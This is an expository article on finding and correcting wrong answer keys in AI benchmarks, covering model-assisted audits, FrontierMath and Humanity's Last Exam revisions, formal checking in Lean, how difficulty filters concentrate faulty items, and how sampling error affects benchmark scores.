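In 2024, when a cheap judge model's grades differed from human grades on 14% of answers, the integer rule was clearly safer. When the judge's error rate is about 1% or less, richer answers are usually the better choice for olympiad problems. Grading errors are also easier to fix than errors introduced by rewriting problems, because the evaluator only has to run a better grader on the stored responses.

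Wrongly rejecting even 1.5% of correct answers matters for the strongest models. With the error rates of the IMO-AnswerBench judge, a model that really solves 95% of the problems scores 93.6%, and more than a fifth of its answers marked wrong are correct. But a high score leaves few rejections to check. On 50 problems with four runs each, there would be about 13, which a person can read in an afternoon.

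## Using language models to find errors in the answer key

Answers that the grader rejects are also a good place to look for errors in the key. When a strong model misses an item, either the model or the item is wrong, and a faulty item becomes a more likely explanation as models improve. An audit based on this idea has four steps.

1. Run several strong models on every item, preferably from different developers.
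2. Flag the items where they disagree with the key, and start with those where they agree with one another.
3. Have a person re-solve each flagged item, ideally before seeing the key or the models' answers.
4. Correct the item if the fault has a clear repair, and remove it otherwise.

The flagging rule determines how much the person has to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer in the key, and three models each solve 90% of the items, with independent mistakes that almost never coincide:

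| Flag an item if | Items to check | Key errors found | Key errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model disagrees with the key | 307 | 50 | 0 |
| All three give the same other answer | 36 | 36 | 14 |

Real models share mistakes, so unanimous disagreement with the key is weaker evidence of an error than the second row suggests. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave medical exam questions to twelve models. On 94 of the questions that all twelve missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection. The objection stood after both reviews in 59 of the 94 cases (63%). Both reviewers were models, and doctors might have decided some cases differently.

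Even a crude audit can find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested statistical reasoning with 73 multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers checked by hand every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answers in the key, both from a high-school exam. The other questions they checked were hard, needed an image or referred to another question.

A builder can also ask a model to read each problem and its solution and list any errors. This can find faults in items that every model gets right, but the number of errors reported depends heavily on the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tests models on finding errors in 200 mathematics preprints. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, and the other models reported between 2 and 7. Someone therefore has to check the reported errors before counting them as real.

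### "Platinum" versions of older sets

By early 2025 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and many researchers put the remaining misses down to bad items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks, using random samples of the large ones. They inspected every question that at least one leading model had missed, corrected wrong answers, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible. Six of the fifteen are mathematical:

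| Set | Questions examined | Removed | Answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 159 | 9 | 0 |
| SingleEq | 109 | 9 | 0 |
| MultiArith | 174 | 3 | 3 |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| MMLU High School Math | 270 | 2 | 0 |

Bad questions outnumber wrong answers in the answer key by more than ten to one. One GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls and later divides 40 cows among "the twenty stalls", so no answer can be right. In the GSM8K sample, 27 of the 300 questions (9%) were faulty, although Vendrow and colleagues give 5% in their introduction.

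The assumption was only partly right. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty items caused more than half of the models' misses, but on most of them no model of the time answered every valid question correctly. Newer models are stronger, but the method is still useful because every miss on a clean set is a real mistake by the model.

Statistical patterns can shorten the search for errors. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so a question where weak models do as well or better is worth checking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such patterns to rank questions for expert review. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, *Fantastic Bugs*, up to 84% of the top-ranked questions were flawed. A common fault was to treat percentage change as linear. For example, something worth $100 that loses 10% of its value each year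 is worth $81 after two years, but a key with this fault lists $80.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) applied a method from educational testing to benchmarks for reward models, which score other models' answers. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or were a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. At these rates, flagging 50 of 1,000 items would catch about 40 bad ones but miss about 28.

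### FrontierMath

FrontierMath contains original problems rather than contest problems. Expert mathematicians wrote them, and other experts vetted them. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

Epoch AI began with small corrections, fixing two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The first problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 gained a point. The second had an error in the problem statement. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

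Epoch AI also corrected one of the public sample problems. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was the correct answer to the misstated problem. Agreement between models on a twelve-digit number that isn't in the key is very strong evidence that the item is faulty.

On May 11, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12, with these changes:

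| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Early flags covered about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117. The full review found 147 faulty problems, so it added around 30 even if every early flag was valid. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers, probably because Tier 4's research problems are harder to repair.

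Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar. On version 1, Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4. On version 2, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Fable 5 is much stronger, so the difference between these scores does not measure the effect of the corrections.

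The private part of Tiers 1–3 dates from February 2025, so many of the errors had probably gone unnoticed for more than a year. Few outsiders could have found them, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems. In November 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no corrections after June.

### Humanity's Last Exam

For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the statement, answer and solution of each question, models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the results. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams then separately proposed repairs for the rest, and a final reviewer chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689, more than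 a quarter of the exam, whose validity remained uncertain.

Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 668 questions had usable answers. The scores give a better estimate of the share of questions whose statement or answer changed. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on those questions and 7.8 points on the whole text-only test, so they must make up about 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of that test. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also give 26%.

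Among the mathematics questions that the team did not accept unchanged, more than 92% had a valid statement, but 37% had a wrong answer. In the older word problems, by contrast, most of the errors were in the wording. Experts who write hard problems seem to make fewer mistakes in stating them than in solving them.

All the models' scores rose, and the order of the seven models in the team's results table stayed the same. Two of the models are Alibaba's own, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 8.2 points was unremarkable. Newer models have since replaced them all. Zhai and colleagues also found that models tended to be confident when they were marked wrong on questions with a faulty statement or answer, so confident disagreement with the key is another useful sign that a question may be faulty.

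### Separating model, grader and benchmark errors

A rejected answer can also result from bad grading, and an auditor who doesn't distinguish the causes may change a correct key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists assign each rejected answer to one of three causes. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound item. In a grader error, the item is sound but the grader rejected a correct answer. A benchmark error is a fault in the problem statement or the reference answer.

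On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

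The model was at fault in under 5% of the cases. Most grader errors came from rule-based programs that failed to recognize equal expressions.

HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, contains a key error that anyone can verify. One observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, in another frame of reference, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at an angle of 3π/4 to both. If θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j, the problem is to find

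(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄).

The key gives −√2. That is impossible, because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so neither part of the fraction can be negative. To find the right answer, note that changing the observer multiplies each 1 − cos θᵢⱼ by one factor for star i and one for star j. These factors cancel in

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)],

since each star appears once above and once below the line. The first observer sees equal angles, so this expression equals 1 for both observers. The required fraction is therefore

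(1 − cos θ₁₂) / (1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2,

which is GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. Whoever wrote the key lost the 2 in the last line.

After the reviewers removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The evidence that those questions were faulty is the reviewers' reasons for rejecting each one, not the higher score, because removing questions that a model keeps failing always raises its average. Before the audit, the model's average was equivalent to about 95.5 right answers out of 202. If all of them were among the 116 questions that remained, removing the other 86 would by itself raise the score to 82%.

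The remaining two benchmarks received a fuller audit, in which experts examined questions regardless of the model's answers and repaired faulty ones where possible. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they examined in CritPt, a test of research-level physics. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt.

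Faulty statements explain little of the rise on CritPt. On the 56 questions, the model scored 82.6% with the original wording when graded against answers the experts had worked out themselves. The lower score, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers all 70 questions, but even if every right answer had been among the 56, the model would have scored only 40% on those. The rest of the gap must come from the official grading, the official answers or different test conditions. CritPt's answers are secret, so outsiders can't tell which.

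### Errors that models do not reveal

An audit based on disagreement misses an error when the models give the same answer as the key. Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because every model may read an ambiguous question the way its writer did. *Jais 3* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its audit of Arabic benchmarks, which removed 199 of the 7,017 questions in one mathematics set.

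Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found only 20 sound. Before any repair, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the key at least once in four attempts on 36 questions, so at least 16 of those were faulty. An audit limited to the 14 questions that the model failed four times would have missed more than half of the 30 faulty ones. Some of the faulty questions that the model matched may have lacked an assumption, which it filled in as the writer intended.

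Comparing models' answers with the key also misses errors that leave the answer unchanged. In a controlled test, *FormInv* (2026) planted errors in reworded mathematical statements that models had to judge true or false. On each of the eight items where the error reversed the truth, at least six of the eight models disagreed with the label. This comparison could not reveal the remaining error, because the reworded statement was false and its label was already "false".

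Models may also have memorized a wrong key. Land found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models, which is consistent with contamination. Misprints are the best test for memorization. No plausible reasoning leads to 61 for the Indian olympiad problem whose answer is 26, so a model that answers 61 was probably trained on the provisional key. This test is another reason to keep a record of rejected answers.

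Checking a random sample of items on which the models and the key agree gives an estimate of how many errors the audit missed. *From Small to Large* added 60 questions that all twelve models had solved and mixed them with the others so the auditor couldn't tell them apart. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if a reviewer finds no errors in 60 such items, up to about 5% of the items they were drawn from could still be faulty.

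### Corrections to olympiad sets

Corrections to released olympiad sets have often started with a single reader, as in AMO-Bench, or a chance discovery, as in Omni-MATH. Comparing the key with the answers of strong models would catch some errors of this kind and miss others:

| Known error | Would models' answers reveal it? |
|---|---|
| RIMO lists 4 as the smallest suitable n that isn't prime, and 1 is correct | Yes, unless the models also overlook 1 |
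| Omni-MATH lists four pairs (m, n) and omits (9, 2) | Yes, GPT-5 described the full set |
| AMO-Bench's Problem 35 said "positive" for "non-negative" | Only if the models take the wording literally |
| EEFSUVA's printed solution contains the false sum 338 + 137 = 505 | No, because the final answer is right |

Stronger models are more likely to solve RIMO's problem correctly, but they may also be better at guessing the intended meaning of Problem 35. An auditor can ask the models to report any ambiguity or contradiction in the statement before they answer, which makes a misprint less likely to go unnoticed when a model makes a sensible guess.

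### Models correcting the test that scores them

These audits are somewhat circular. The models select the items that people review, so nearly every correction raises the models' scores. If only one model selects the items, the audit also favors that model over others, because it removes wrong keys that lower the model's score and keeps wrong keys that match its answers. Developers also run such audits themselves. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements and then scored its own Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.4% on the corrected version.

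The usual reply is that the models only show where to look, and a person then checks a specific argument. The problem about the stars supports this reply, since a reader can see without trusting any model that −√2 is impossible. The research questions collected in Leipzig also support it. An AI review flagged 16 possible problems, and Stump and colleagues removed three questions and revised twelve statements, mostly in minor ways. During later tests, the question writers corrected four more answers. Three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers, but the fourth differed from both the key and the model's answer, so adopting the model's answer would have replaced one error in the key with another.

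Checking the model's argument also helps avoid changing a correct answer. A comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a contest problem about a grasshopper jumping along a number line. Gemini kept marking the official answer as wrong, even after it was given the human solution. Another reader found that Gemini's argument relied on a false assumption, that if the grasshopper eventually visits every positive integer, the density of visited positions must approach 1. A counterexample is the sequence 1, 4, 2, 8, 3, 16, 5, 32, …, which alternates between jumping far ahead and returning to the smallest unvisited positive integer. It reaches every positive integer, but the share of visited positions up to its farthest point tends to 0.

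Human review is a weaker check if the reviewer starts from the model's opinion. On four of the physics benchmarks, reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review along with the question, so their verdicts weren't independent of it. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose different causes for 56 of them, so a third reviewer had to decide. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers outlined their own approach before reading any reference solution, which is safer, but each question had only one reviewer.

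Harder problems make it harder to find enough qualified people. Ansari and colleagues could cover only 56 of CritPt's 70 questions because they didn't have enough experts. In mathematics, peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. If models can solve problems that the available reviewers can't, the reviewers can no longer re-solve every flagged item.

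Reviewers can still ask the model for evidence that is easier to check than a full solution. If the key's minimum is too high, the model should be able to produce an example with a smaller value. If the key omits a solution, the model should be able to give it, as with the pair (9, 2). But an example can't show that no better example or further solution exists, so the reviewer needs a proof. In these cases, a formal proof can replace much of the expert's work.

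### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. To confirm an item in an answer key, someone writes the problem and its listed answer as a formal statement, and a model searches for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to read it, which matters because machine-written proofs can be very long. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about 14 million lines of code.

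Lean guarantees only the formal statement, which may not match the problem. RIMO's question about the table of rounded fractions, where the key lists 4 instead of 1, is a good example. A faithful translation makes 4 impossible to prove, so the attempt exposes the error. Two small slips in the translation change the result:

| Formal condition on n | Smallest n with the required sum | What happens to the listed answer, 4 |
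|---|---|---|
| n ≥ 1 and not prime (faithful) | 1 | Lean can't confirm it |
| n ≥ 1 and composite | 4 | Lean confirms the wrong key |
| Not prime, with n ≥ 1 left out | 0 | Lean can't confirm it, and the "correct" answer becomes 0 |

The last row appears because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and an empty table has sum 0, as the formula requires. The second slip is more dangerous because a translator who shares the original writer's oversight would produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. The translator should therefore work from the printed wording alone, and a second person should compare the few lines of code with the problem and test them on small cases.

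Problems in some subjects are also difficult to state in Lean. In January 2026, its main library had no definition of the Bessel function, which is standard in physics. A benchmark builder who needs such an object has to define it first, and a mistake in the definition would affect every statement that uses it.

Unsolved problems have no answer key to check, but a formal proof can take its place. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were open as of August 2026. Each has a formal statement in Lean, which a model must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. People or models had solved 17 of them by late October, according to Epoch AI (2026). Lean can check a proof of any length, but if a statement omits one of Erdős's conditions, a model may find an easy counterexample that leaves his question open.

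## How key errors and difficulty filters change a model's score

No audit finds every key error, and those that remain lower a model's score by a predictable amount. Let e be the share of items with a wrong answer in the key, a the model's true accuracy, and m the chance that it gives the listed answer when that answer is wrong. The expected score is

s = (1 − e)a + em.

With e = 5%, a = 98% and m = 0, the score is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%. A model that answered every problem correctly would still lose 5 of the 6.9 missing points. The share of misses caused by faulty items varies greatly between real benchmarks. In the older sets that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, it was 93% on one set and zero on another.

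Wrong keys also bring models closer together. If two models have the same m, the gap between their scores shrinks by the factor 1 − e:

| Share of wrong keys | Model with 98% accuracy | Model with 90% accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 |
| 5% | 93.1% | 85.5% | 7.6 |
| 26% | 72.5% | 66.6% | 5.9 |
| 42% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 4.6 |

The last two rows use the estimated share of faulty items in the text part of Humanity's Last Exam and the share of FrontierMath problems with errors before June 2026. Both rows are worst cases, because models may still have been able to match the answers to some faulty items.

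A 5% error rate in the answer key hardly changes the gap between the two models' scores, but it does change the ratio of their failure rates. The weaker model's true failure rate is five times the stronger one's (10% against 2%), but its measured failure rate is only about twice as high (14.5% against 6.9%).

The order of the models can change only if they differ in m. Suppose the better model has a = 98% and m = 0, while a rival with a = 95% has memorized most of the wrong keys, giving it m = 0.8. The rival then scores 90.25% + 4% = 94.25%, above the better model's 93.1%. In general, the rival comes out ahead if its m exceeds the better model's by more than (1 − e)/e times the true gap in accuracy. With e = 5% that factor is 19, so a 3-point lead is reversed if the difference in m is above 0.57, and memorization cannot reverse a lead of more than 5.3 points. An m of 0.8 is possible, since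 Land found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels.

A model can also match a wrong key without having seen the test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. On two image sets, larger classifiers reproduced the systematic errors more than small ones did, but correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models on either set.

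### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Builders who want a hard test often apply a difficulty filter, a rule that drops problems which chosen models already solve. Take 1,000 candidate problems, 30 of them with wrong keys, and keep only those that one model "fails". The model really fails a share 1 − a of the 970 sound problems. It also appears to fail the other 30, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key and a mistaken one almost never does. The share of wrong keys among the problems kept is therefore

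e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

| Accuracy of the filter model | Sound problems kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 98% | 19 | 30 | 61% |

The filter multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by 1/(1 − a), which is 2, 10 or 50 in these three cases. An error rate of 3% in the keys does little harm in an ordinary test but can ruin one filtered with a strong model.

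The formula assumes that m is close to zero. If the filter model matches 30% of the wrong keys, the 61% in the last row falls to 52%. Wrong keys that result from a common mistake are the easiest to match. For example, RIMO lists 4 as the smallest suitable number that isn't prime, but the correct answer is 1. A model that also overlooks 1 appears to solve the problem, so the filter removes that problem.

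The best measurement of the effect comes from image recognition. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied hundreds of filters to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers whose labels people have rechecked twice. By the main recheck, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that one older classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong. Only 11% of these 1,892 images are correctly labeled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard image a benchmark builder would want.

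Guo's figures also show that m can be well above zero. ResNet-50 fails on about a quarter of the images, so if it had failed on every mislabeled one, 44% of its failures would have had wrong labels. The measured share was 28%, which implies that it matched the wrong label on roughly a third of the mislabeled images. A classifier chooses among only 1,000 labels and has probably learned from training labels with similar mistakes. A ten-digit contest answer is harder to match by accident, so wrong answer keys could be more concentrated among a model's failures on a mathematics benchmark.

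In the same experiment, the strictest filter picked out wrong labels about as well as a ranking by the classifiers' confidence, a common way to search for label errors (61% against 58%). An audit of an answer key also starts with the items that every strong model misses. A builder who keeps those items without checking them again is making a benchmark out of the problems an auditor would first suspect of having wrong answers.

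People who prepare training data make the opposite choice. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, describes a collection of about 700,000 mathematics problems. The team sampled 16 solutions to each problem and removed the easy problems and those the model never solved. It also removed problems where most of the samples agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. Losing some sound hard problems does little harm in training, but those problems are the most valuable ones in a benchmark.

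Faulty items are also concentrated among the hardest ones in text benchmarks. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of a large multiple-choice test, 374 of 5,984 items had known faults. Their average difficulty was +1.86 on a scale where the other items averaged −0.10, so selecting the hardest items would also have selected the faulty ones. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), 17 models answered finance exam questions, and 141 of the 188 questions that all of them failed lacked some necessary context. On 41 of the 188, all 17 models chose the same wrong option, which may indicate a trap or a wrong key.

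### AMO-Bench's rule

An and colleagues kept a problem for AMO-Bench only if at least two advanced models failed to solve it consistently, which means that each got at least one of three attempts wrong. A wrong key makes every attempt look wrong, so a problem with one nearly always passes. How many sound problems pass depends on the models. The next table assumes three filter models that succeed independently, with 3% wrong keys among the candidates:

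| Chance of solving a sound problem in one attempt | Sound problems kept | Wrong keys among the problems kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 3% |
| 90% | 18% | 15% |
| 98% | 1% | 76% |

The filter probably let most sound candidates through in October 2025, since most models scored below 40% on the finished set. The same rule would reject far more sound candidates today, because the strongest models solve nearly every olympiad problem.

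Expert review before the filter offset the effect by lowering e. If it cut wrong keys from 3% to 1% of the candidates, the 15% in the middle row would fall to 5%. Later model results also support at least 36 of the 50 answers, since the best models in 2025 solved over 70% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. A long numerical answer is unlikely to be wrong if a model reaches it on its own. At most 14 answers lack this support.

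The misworded Problem 35, which a reader caught after release, had the kind of error that a filter favors.

The twelve Apex problems had no such support at first, but the model must have matched at least ten of the answers to score 80% later.

Human checking after the filter also works. To make ImageNet-A, people selected clear images from photographs that a classifier had misclassified. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. In the mathematical example with 49 survivors, a blind solver who catches 95% of the wrong keys would reduce the share of problems with wrong keys from 61% to 7%, but the set would shrink to about 21 problems.

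### Scoring models on problems chosen against them

A difficulty filter also distorts comparisons between models even when every answer key is right. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate problems, including 10 that the other misses. If the builder keeps only the 40 problems that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 25%.

Testing A again would raise its score a little, because some of its failures were bad luck. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of missing it four times in a row. But A would still be tested on problems that suit it badly.

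Humanity's Last Exam is a large-scale example of the problem, since it rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. When it came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Newer models score far higher. Most of that rise must be real progress, but the scores overstate it because the builders did not use the newer models to filter the questions.

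Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on language tasks. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy examples from four datasets, then scored all 18 on what was left. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about a third. The ranking changed with the choice of filter model, and models built on the same base as the filter lost the most. Filtering also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed. These models are now obsolete, but the way filtering distorts scores does not depend on how strong the models are.

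AMO-Bench's rule spreads the disadvantage over several models. An and colleagues mention GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models as examples of those they used, but don't give versions. In their 2025 results, Qwen3-235B came second with 47.8%, just ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 with 47.6%. If they filtered the problems with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-235B, the filtering alone could explain that difference. Benchmark builders can avoid this doubt by filtering with models they don't rank.

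### Sampling error on small sets

Filtering leaves fewer problems, and chance then plays a larger part in the score. EEFSUVA has 39 problems, so each is worth 2.6 points. GPT-5's 2025 score of 36% has a standard error of

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 39) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average over many problems roughly follows a bell curve.

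That approximation is poor for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. The interval also shrinks to nothing at 0% and 100%, and on a 30-problem contest it extends past 100% for any score above about 89%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a score p on n problems is

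(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval for GPT-5's score on EEFSUVA runs from 23% to 52%. Khatibi and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0%. For that score, the usual formula gives an error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 9%.

Running each problem several times helps only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variance in a score from n problems with K runs each:

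(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Here x is the model's success rate on a problem, so Var(x) measures how much the problems differ. E[σ²] is the average variance of a single attempt at a given problem. More runs reduce only this part. In Miller's example the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. For a set of 50 problems, the standard errors are then:

| Runs per problem | Standard error in points |
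|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 |

An and colleagues ran each of their 50 problems 32 times and found that, with this many runs, the order of the models was rarely due to chance. A different 50 problems of the same kind could still produce a different order. In October 2025, GPT-5 led Qwen3-235B by 52.4% to 47.8% on the full set but trailed it by 54.8% to 56.2% on the 39 problems that a program can grade. These figures imply that GPT-5 scored about 44% on the other eleven and Qwen about 18%.

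Balunovic and colleagues treat repeated runs of the same problems as independent answers, which can make their accuracy intervals too narrow. In Miller's example, treating four runs of 50 problems as 200 independent answers gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5.0.

For their rankings, however, they use a paired test, which compares two models problem by problem. This removes much of the luck in the choice of problems, since a hard selection lowers both scores. Suppose two models each attempt 50 problems once and score 60% and 50%. If the scores are treated as independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points. If both models solved 22 of the problems, only the higher-scoring model solved another eight, and only the other solved another three, the paired standard error is 6.5 points, so the gap could still easily be due to chance.

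Miller also derives how many problems a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, with so many runs that their noise disappears, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω²/δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' success rates on a problem. For a difference of 3 points, Miller takes ω² = 1/9 and gets 969. But that value contains a slip. Two evenly spread success rates with a correlation of 0.5 give

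ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12,

and 727 problems are enough. By the same formula, a set of 50 can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points.

Several versions of one problem measure a model's score less precisely than the same number of separate problems. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 questions from a collection in which each grade-school template comes in many versions. A small model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each question came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten versions each of ten templates. If each problem has V versions and their results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). In these data, ρ was about 0.74. If the versions in MathConstruct were equally correlated, its 475 versions would give about the same precision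 as 156 separate problems.

Taking several different problems from one contest probably does much less harm. Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.034 for programming tasks drawn from the same code collection.

### More problems or better-checked ones

The more time experts spend checking problems, the less they have for finding new ones. Suppose a team has 300 expert hours. Finding a problem, preparing it and reading its published solution takes one hour and leaves 8% of the answer keys wrong. Having an expert also solve each problem without seeing the published solution takes two more hours and cuts the share of wrong keys to 1%. The team can build 300 problems without this extra check or 100 with it.

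The next table compares the two plans for models that attempt each problem once and whose answers never match a wrong key. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias from wrong keys and the squared sampling error.

| True accuracy | 300 problems: expected score | Typical error in points | 100 problems: expected score | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 2.8 | 19.8% | 4.0 |
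| 50% | 46.0% | 4.9 | 49.5% | 5.0 |
| 97% | 89.2% | 8.0 | 96.0% | 2.2 |

The larger set is better for weak models, and the plans are about equal for a model that scores 50%. Checking the answer key is far more useful for a model that scores near 100%, because sampling error shrinks toward that end of the scale while the bias from key errors grows.

The larger set ranks models more reliably at every level, unless one of them has memorized wrong keys. Having three times as many problems reduces the sampling error by a factor of 1.7, while the additional wrong keys shrink the expected gap between models' scores by only 7%. A team that only wants to know which model is better can tolerate a fair number of wrong keys, but it should not treat the best model's measured error rate of 10% as the share of olympiad problems the model fails.

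With a difficulty filter, the order of the work matters more than the choice between the two plans. Suppose the team keeps only the problems that a 90% model fails:

| Plan for 300 hours | Problems in the final set | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Light checks on 300 problems, then the filter | 52 | 47% |
| Blind solutions to 100 problems, then the filter | 11 | 9% |
| Light checks on 223 problems, the filter, then blind solutions to the 38 left | 23 | 10% |

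Solving after the filter gives twice as many problems as solving before it, at nearly the same error rate. The advantage would be somewhat smaller in practice, because the sound problems left after a filter are hard and would take longer than two hours to solve.

### What a benchmark should report

Readers most need an estimate of the key error rate, but builders seldom give one. A builder can estimate it by having someone solve a random sample of items without seeing the key. Two wrong keys in a sample of 60 give an estimate of 3.3%, with a Wilson interval from 0.9% to 11.4%. On such a test, a model that solves every problem correctly may score only 93%. The sample must include items where models' answers matched the key, since sampling only their misses would greatly overstate the error rate.

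If the builder used a difficulty filter, the report should name the models and their versions, the number of attempts, and the number of problems before and after filtering. Readers can use these counts to calculate the largest possible share of wrong keys in the final set. If 3% of the candidates had wrong keys and the filter kept 20% of all problems, at most 15% of the final set can have wrong keys. Guo also recommends that builders test their filter on data with corrected labels and publish the error rate among the problems it keeps. The results table should mark every model that was used in the selection.

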